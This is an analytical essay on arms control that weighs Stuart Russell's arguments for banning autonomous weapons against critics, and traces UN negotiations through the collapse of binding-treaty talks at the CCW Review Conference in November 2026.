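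The legal scholar Sean Watts has studied which weapons states are willing to regulate. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) found that some features of these weapons make regulation more likely and others make it less likely. He judged that states were unlikely to accept specific rules soon, especially because nobody was sure how effective the weapons would be. This objection is subtler than saying that the weapons are too useful to ban. Russell is asking states to give up weapons before they know how useful those weapons are, which states hesitate to do.

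AFP's *'Killer robots' talks in battle against the clock* (2026) describes armies turning to AI to find and strike targets faster and more accurately. Before November's conference, the United States and Russia were expected to oppose negotiations on binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

Ukraine is the obvious test, but much of the evidence from there concerns cheap drones rather than autonomy. Russell told the Lords in 2023 that human pilots were using drones to drop grenades into trenches and find targets for artillery, and that this was probably raising casualties among soldiers. By January 2026, Samuel Bendett and David Kirichenko were writing of an "Accelerating Autonomous Arms Race in Ukraine" in the Modern War Institute's *Autonomy Papers 2* (2026), a West Point collection. But the term "AI drones" can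 mislead. A drone that steers itself through the last stretch of its flight is not an autonomous weapon on the definition Russell uses if its pilot chose whom to attack.

The best-known possible case of autonomous weapons being used in combat is the Kargu-2 in Libya, but the evidence is thinner than Russell suggests. He writes that in 2020 Kargus autonomously "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters. "Autonomously" is his own word, and "remotely", which he quotes from the UN report, could equally describe a piloted drone. Turkey's ambassador came to a CCW meeting in May 2023 with a prepared statement accusing the international community of slander. Russell has copies of the manufacturer's advertisements, which show what it promised buyers but not how anyone used the weapon in a particular attack. The drones' logs might settle that. Whether or not the Kargus chose their own targets,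 they were in Libya during a complete UN arms embargo, which supports Russell's warning about proliferation but also counts against international bans.

Russell generally answers the point that autonomous weapons are useful by arguing that the advantage cancels out once both sides have them. He also thinks that human pilots do better than autonomy when a force uses only a few small drones, so an army would lose little by giving up autonomy at that scale. Jamming could undermine this argument by cutting pilots off from their drones. Trials of small piloted and autonomous weapons under heavy jamming would show how much an army loses by signing a treaty. If the pilots do badly, the case for a treaty rests on mutual restraint, and each side will want proof that the other is complying.

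### Choosing the victims

Autonomous weapons might be more discriminating than chemical or biological weapons, because gas drifts with the wind and an infection can spread to anyone. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in an article excerpted by Georgia Tech (2015) that autonomous weapons might cause fewer civilian casualties than human fighters, and that calls for an outright ban were therefore premature.

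Russell gives Arkin much the same answer he gave the American and British delegations. In *Robots in war*, he writes that assuming armies would use autonomous weapons just as they now use soldiers is like assuming they fire cruise missiles only where they once threw spears. He also finds the argument contradictory, because its supporters think well-trained soldiers break the laws of war so often that robots would do better, yet trust dictators and terrorists to leave a robot's "humanitarian setting" switched on.

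Russell accepts that autonomous weapons can be more selective than gas, but he thinks this makes them worse. A machine that can tell a soldier from a child can also follow an order to kill every male in a city between the ages of 12 and 60, or every member of an ethnic group. He has a moral point, but it weakens the comparison. Armies gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because they could not control them, and they will want to keep a weapon that kills only the people they mean to kill.

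The weapons' accuracy in a war is also uncertain. Researchers have made an algorithm mistake a plastic turtle for a rifle by putting faint markings on it. Russell told the Lords to expect the same trick on the battlefield, with weapons mistaking tanks for ostriches and attacking lampposts as if they were tanks. Kallenborn worries that one drone in a swarm could pass its mistake on to 10,000 others.

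Designers can test whether a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians. The law also requires commanders to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain, and Russell doubts that any laboratory could reproduce the situations in which they make that judgment. Settling Arkin's claim about casualties would require counting civilian deaths over whole wars, rather than errors per mission. Nobody can collect those figures until armies use the weapons widely, and Russell fears that by then it may be too late to ban them.

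### A function, not a substance

A chemist can identify sarin from a sample, but autonomy is harder to identify because it depends on a weapon's software, and the same drone might operate with a pilot at one time and without one at another.

This is one reason governments have struggled to define autonomy. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, complained in CNAS (2015) that delegates at that year's UN meeting held incompatible ideas of it. The robotics researcher Jai Galliott, who had supported the campaign for a ban before changing his mind, called the open letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless" in Galliott (2015), *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*.

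Galliott argued that no robot can really kill without human intervention, according to Toby Walsh's summary in The Conversation, *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*. If programming a weapon counts as intervention, no weapon is autonomous. If it does not, a landmine may be autonomous, since it detects a footstep and explodes without further human action. Kallenborn made the point about landmines to Russell, adding that armed forces explicitly exclude them from the discussion.

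Russell argued that there is no right definition of autonomous weapons. He thinks negotiators should check which weapons a proposed definition includes or excludes, and that arguing over the wording delays deciding what to do.

The older treaties also take into account how a substance is used. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers all toxic chemicals except those held for permitted purposes and in suitable amounts. This exception is needed because chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water. So a treaty can ban one use of an ordinary thing. But an inspector can weigh a stock of chlorine and compare it with what a waterworks needs, while there is no such measure for code.

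A practical test would be to give every delegation the same borderline cases and see whether they agree on which ones count as autonomous weapons. The cases should include a landmine and a missile defence battery. The Israeli Harpy would also be a good case, because it circles an area for up to six hours and dives on whatever matches the target description it was given.

### What inspectors could count

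The philosopher Patrick Lin sympathised with a ban but could not see how it would work. "It's a short hop from innocent research to weaponization," he said in Gizmodo's *Why the argument against a ban on autonomous killer robots*. Lord Lisvane, who chaired the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, raised a similar problem with Russell, saying that inspectors might notice a factory making huge numbers of drones, but that the drones' autonomy might be "just lines and lines of code".

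Because Russell would ban the physical weapon and not the code, inspectors would have to tell a banned weapon from a legal drone built for a pilot. To make this easier, he suggested requiring designers of legal drones to keep any onboard computer physically separate from the circuits that fire the weapon. New software alone could then hardly make the drones autonomous. Without this separation, a government could wait for the inspectors to leave and then quickly reprogram its entire stock.

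He would also have inspectors compare the number of piloted weapons with the number of piloting stations. A state with 10,000 drones could plausibly claim that people pilot them if it had 9,000 stations, but not if it had 50. He would adapt the CWC's controls on precursors, the civilian chemicals that can be made into weapons, to cover civilian products that a manufacturer could divert into autonomous weapons.

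The peers still had some doubts. Lord Triesman asked whether freely available code would let many more armed groups build such weapons. Russell said that the code had been public for years, and that the important question was whether these groups could get enough machines to run it on. He accepts that a treaty could not prevent small numbers of such weapons, since Islamic State had already converted civilian drones to carry weapons. But he does not believe Islamic State could have run a factory making millions.

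This is also his best answer to Evan Ackerman, the robotics editor of IEEE Spectrum. According to VICE's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots*, Ackerman argued that a ban would mean nothing to anyone who wanted to build the weapons. The committee heard 35 witnesses and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. Drone Wars UK considered that title a fair summary of the report's recommendations (*Proceed with caution*, 2023).

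Russell's proposals are ingenious, but they would be demanding for governments to carry out. The separation rule would apply to piloted drones, which armies already rely on and have a reason to automate because of jamming. A cheat could build spare piloting stations. Controls on components would have to cover small motors, cameras and processors, which are used in many ordinary products. Negotiators would learn more about verification from trial inspections at a few drone factories, where the engineers try their best to cheat, than from further argument in Geneva.

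### Chicken wire

Paul Scharre of CNAS led the Pentagon working group behind American policy on autonomy in weapons. He accepted that someone could build the drones in *Slaughterbots* but thought the rest of the story was science fiction. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that the film worked well as propaganda but failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban.

Robert J. Marks (2018), an engineer at Baylor University who also opposes a ban, quotes the four assumptions to which Scharre objected:

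- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". The American government was already working on ways to jam, trap and shoot down small drones, and he thought chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film.

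Chicken wire may protect a building from small drones, but it does little for a crowd in the street. Governments also banned gas even though soldiers had had gas masks since the First World War. So even a good defence would not, by itself, distinguish autonomous weapons from chemical ones.

Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues answered Scharre point by point. In his reply, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre wrote that people who agreed about what was technically feasible could still disagree about how politics and institutions would respond. He conceded that the threat was growing. In the previous few weeks, attackers had sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker. Scharre expected larger, more autonomous attacks, but doubted that armed groups would ever mount one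 large enough to count as mass destruction.

Russell also expects defences to appear, and in Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* he suggested an electromagnetic weapon or a rival cloud of drones. On whether anything would work against millions of attackers, he said only, "I feel like we don't want to find out." A study described by Kallenborn gives a little support to his concern. Students at the Naval Postgraduate School modelled an attack by eight drones on an American destroyer and found that about four typically got through. The study was already a few years old in 2021 and defences may have improved, but few cities have guns comparable to a destroyer's.

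If Scharre is right that governments will not mass-produce these weapons, the weapons will never become as numerous as Russell fears. But those governments would then lose very little under a ban, which weakens the objection that armies need autonomy too much to give it up. It is hard to make both objections about the same small weapons. Military purchases will show which is right, and exercises in which defenders try to protect a town, rather than an air base, would show how well chicken wire works as a defense.

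### Banning only the small ones

Russell's mass-destruction argument is about small weapons, so it supports banning only those, which was the compromise reached at Tegmark's house. In 2021 he suggested that the limit might be a payload of five or 20 kilograms. Others have also preferred partial rules to a ban. *The case for regulating fully autonomous weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, uses the 1996 rules on landmines to argue that the United States, China and Russia would be more likely to comply with regulation than with a ban. Human Rights Watch holds that only an absolute ban would deal with all the objections to the weapons.

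Russell also wants a total ban, largely because it is simple. He expects a size limit to come under constant pressure as manufacturers compete to make cheaper and more agile weapons, and he thinks a black market would probably develop. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use irritant and anaesthetic chemicals as weapons, even though many countries let their police use them, which avoids disputes over which gases are mild enough for war.

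Russell is probably right that a simple rule is easier to defend, but his main argument does not justify one. As he told the Lords, nobody will use an autonomous submarine as a weapon of mass destruction, and "there are few civilians underwater". To ban the larger weapons as well, he has to rely heavily on the principle that machines should not decide whom to kill, but he doubts moral arguments alone will sway governments.

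The United States and Russia could help settle the matter by saying whether they would sign the narrower treaty. Even if they signed, that treaty would be no easier to verify than a broader one, because an inspector could weigh a small drone but would still have to work out whether it was autonomous.

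## What AI researchers and governments have done

In July 2018, three years after the open letter asked governments for a ban, AI researchers pledged to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 organisations and 2,460 individuals had signed when the Future of Life Institute released the pledge at an AI conference in Stockholm. The pledge was a bigger commitment than a petition, and it resembles the 16 scientists' withdrawal from the Fort Detrick symposium.

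The pledge complicates Russell's comparison, though, because its signatories wrote that autonomous weapons have "characteristics quite different" from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They thought this made the danger more urgent, since one group acting alone could start an arms race that the world had neither the technical tools nor the institutions to manage. These differences are a reason to want a treaty, but they also imply that the older treaties may be a poor guide to writing one.

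Opposition to this work extends beyond the people who sign pledges. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and found them overwhelmingly opposed to researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They objected much less to other military work, especially logistics, and Russell takes roughly the same position. But the survey dates from 2019, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and respondents could express disapproval without giving anything up.

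### What the companies did

Russell told the House of Lords in 2023 that the most talented AI researchers refused to work on autonomous weapons. What their employers have done since then only partly supports his claim.

Google promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, co-wrote the post announcing the change. He and his co-author argued that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. The change does not break his personal pledge or show that Google builds autonomous weapons, but Google engineers who want to refuse such work can no longer cite a company rule against it.

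In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and it responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's refusal is a closer parallel to Occidental Petroleum's refusal to sell the army a nerve gas ingredient than anything the researchers had done, and it hurt the company more than signing a public statement would have.

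Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to the weapons on principle, and accepted that they might one day prove critical to national defence, so his objection weakens as the technology improves. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, so the military still had a supplier despite Anthropic's refusal.

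Even if refusals by the most talented researchers held back the most sophisticated autonomous weapons, they might do little to stop the cheap, small anti-personnel ones that worry Russell most. He told the same committee that the code needed for these weapons had been public for years. If so, a manufacturer of the small weapons may not need the most talented researchers.

Russell's 2022 plan relied on professional societies of engineers and computer scientists to turn individual opinions into an official position. Even a unanimous endorsement would have had to influence governments, any one of which can block a decision in Geneva.

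### The talks before November 2026

Members of the CCW held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up an official Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2021 the group failed to agree on a report. At their five-yearly review conference that December, the CCW's members told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Russell blamed the stalemate on the United States and Russia, which he said had some support from Britain, Israel and Australia.

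In 2023 governments gave the group a more specific task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", which can be a treaty or something weaker. This mandate was the group's first to last three years, and the Dutch government welcomed the chance to concentrate on a tangible result.

The group adopted its text on 4 September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest account of the text. The text defines the weapons much as Russell does, and leaves out cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing.

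The text also calls on states to keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets and where and how long they operate, and be able to switch them off where feasible. It adds that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

This was real progress for a group that had spent years arguing over definitions. But the International Committee of the Red Cross pointed out that the experts had not agreed on what to prohibit. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour nobody can predict. Banning weapons that target people is close to banning small weapons, which Russell considers better than nothing, but the Red Cross ban would cover weapons of any size. The ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but did not reach the final text. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told Reuters that the United States and Russia had weakened the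 document.

Supporters of a treaty had a much easier time at the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Another resolution in 2024 led to consultations in New York. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge CCW members to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The vote gave the CCW conference political encouragement but did not bind it.

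### Five days in Geneva

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November with 128 states entitled to take part in decisions. Its Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, had proposed two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol. Russia first objected to letting the European Union, an observer, speak. Members never managed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, explained in Deen (2026), *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that as a result the delegates met informally all week and could not review the convention.

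Rauf blamed Russia but also said that many delegations had come to see the EU as disruptive and hypocritical in arms control meetings, because it spoke forcefully about Ukraine and was relatively quiet about Gaza and Iran. The row over observers was therefore partly about other wars, but it used up time that supporters of a treaty needed.

Most governments wanted binding rules. In August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them CCW members. Halfway through the conference, its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a much higher count. The two counts measure slightly different things, and the first included some states outside the CCW, so 98 can't safely be treated as a share of the 128 members.

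France and Germany were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. By the opening day, a Human Rights Watch official was telling Reuters that the two countries, with Britain, proposed leaving the legal status open. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's report on the outcome, lists all three among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. These accounts may describe different stages of the bargaining, but they suggest that some of the majority's support was fairly weak.

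The main proposals differed in what the experts would write and how long they would have, as 日本時事新聞 sets out:

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
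| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| What the conference adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on the laws of war and clearly favours a treaty, followed the drafts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Earlier in the week, he reports, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But by Thursday evening, all the important words were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark language they have not agreed on. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

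On Friday afternoon, delegates in a closed meeting saw a new proposal to negotiate a "framework protocol". Hardly anyone seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is already a framework to which members add protocols. The wording soon changed back to "protocol". It then changed to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, which members would presume to be a protocol, and later that presumption was dropped.

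At about two on Saturday morning, the text was an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By then, supporters of a treaty had given up any promise that the result would be binding. Russia still objected, reportedly to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that would let him agree to any negotiations. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The conference ended shortly before five.

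Løvold blames both powers in his headline and describes both as gradually weakening the text during the week. But diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, had been looking for words that everyone could accept. On this evidence, Russia was the main obstacle on the last night, and the United States had helped to weaken the proposal before then.

Under the resulting mandate, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and recommend in 2028 whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. They are also to consider whether existing law needs to be codified or developed. They will meet for ten days in each of the next two years, starting on 1 March 2027.

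The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward", in a statement that Ziegler (2026) reprints in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Max Tegmark called it "an empty agreement". Both have a case. The previous mandate was to assemble elements of an instrument, and the new one is to write the instrument itself. But governments used the same phrase, "elaborate, by consensus", in 2021, and any one of them can still stop the experts from recommending a treaty.

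### Why Washington and Moscow refused

In a working paper of 4 November, the American government said it preferred a non-binding document because governments could revise it as technology and military practice change, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits.

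A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, because states still had basic disagreements. American officials feared that a treaty would prevent countries that obeyed it from using the technology in legitimate and even life-saving ways. They instead offered a political declaration, which the US government describes as ten measures covering every military use of AI.

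The argument about flexibility has some force. A treaty written in 2015 might have contained a definition that no longer made sense in 2026, and amending a treaty is slow. The argument about speed is weaker, because the first version on the American timetable would be ready only at the end of 2029. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. Ratification would add time, but the treaty's supporters could still finish before the first American version was ready.

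On the day the conference opened, Russian foreign ministry official Konstantin Vorontsov said that existing international law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that Russia did not think the time had come to add restrictions or prohibitions. Quoted in RT's *МИД России выступил против новых ограничений на автономное оружие* (2026), he called for a "balanced" mandate that took account of every member's position and built on what members had already agreed. In 2017 the Russian ambassador had told Russell that such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. Semi-autonomous weapons were already in use in Ukraine when Vorontsov spoke.

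Supporters of a treaty accept that existing law covers these weapons but think it leaves too much unsettled. The Red Cross says humanitarian law does not adequately address their specific risks. For example, the law requires a commander to distinguish civilians from combatants but does not specify how predictable a machine must be before the commander may rely on it to do so. The seven states that wanted a protocol in a year argued that governments should settle the remaining disagreements by negotiating instead of repeating the same discussion. Brazil's delegate told the conference, "We are late", and said the weapons were already in use.

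Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, came closest to Russell's main argument when he warned that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible. Neither the United States nor Russia said much in response. Their reasons concern whether the law is adequate for responsible armed forces, while Russell is worried about what happens when everybody else has the weapons too. His argument is good, but the governments he most needs to persuade have not accepted it, or perhaps do not think it urgent.

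A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. The protocol against blinding lasers, adopted in 1995 before any army had used them, had 111 parties in May 2026, fewer than the convention itself. The United States and Russia could have let the others negotiate and then refused to join. They resisted anyway, which suggests they thought a treaty might matter even to states outside it, by stigmatizing the weapons or putting pressure on their allies.

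### Going around the CCW

Russell predicted in 2022 that diplomacy would "inevitably" move to the General Assembly. He thought it might also leave the UN altogether, and he had a precedent for each route.

For the first, he cited the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, on which he had worked. It stalled in 1996 in the Conference on Disarmament, which also decides by consensus, so its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it. The Assembly could do the same for autonomous weapons, and the October vote suggests that enough states would vote for it.

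But the Assembly's vote did not bring the test ban into force. The treaty cannot take legal effect until 44 named states ratify it. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea tested nuclear weapons in the 25 years after the vote, so the treaty may have restrained governments without being in force. It helped that a worldwide network of sensors could detect a nuclear explosion, whereas a drone that chooses its own target produces no comparable signal.

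Russell cited the treaty against anti-personnel landmines as a precedent for the second route. Six nongovernmental organisations began campaigning for it in the early 1990s. Sympathetic governments took up the cause when the CCW's rules on mines disappointed them, and they agreed a total ban in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Campaigners later used the same method against cluster munitions in the Oslo Process. Rauf thinks that whether states try it for autonomous weapons depends on what the CCW produces by 2028 and whether the majority has the political will to leave, while Løvold thinks states have already waited long enough.

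A treaty of this kind could be stricter because its supporters would not need to make concessions to win anyone's consent. For example, they could include the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Members could also stop their own companies from making or exporting the weapons, and refuse to help allies use them.

Japan has long had doubts about rules without the main powers. It told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and that every state with advanced technology should take part. 日本時事新聞 defends this position by arguing that a treaty without the United States, China, Russia and North Korea would restrain Japan without limiting its neighbours' weapons. The landmine ban gives that worry some support. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

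Russell's strongest argument concerns mass production, and he wants inspectors in the factories. But if the big manufacturing countries stayed outside the treaty, their factories could keep supplying the market, and terrorists could still buy the weapons. A treaty without those countries would do more to stigmatize the weapons than to limit their supply, so it would depend heavily on the moral case that Russell once thought governments would ignore.

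Alternatively, the main powers could reach an understanding themselves, as Nixon's decision on biological weapons came before the treaty that banned them. The American delegation said in Geneva that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week. The Guardian reported that China, despite its abstention in October, was among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. The Americans remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.
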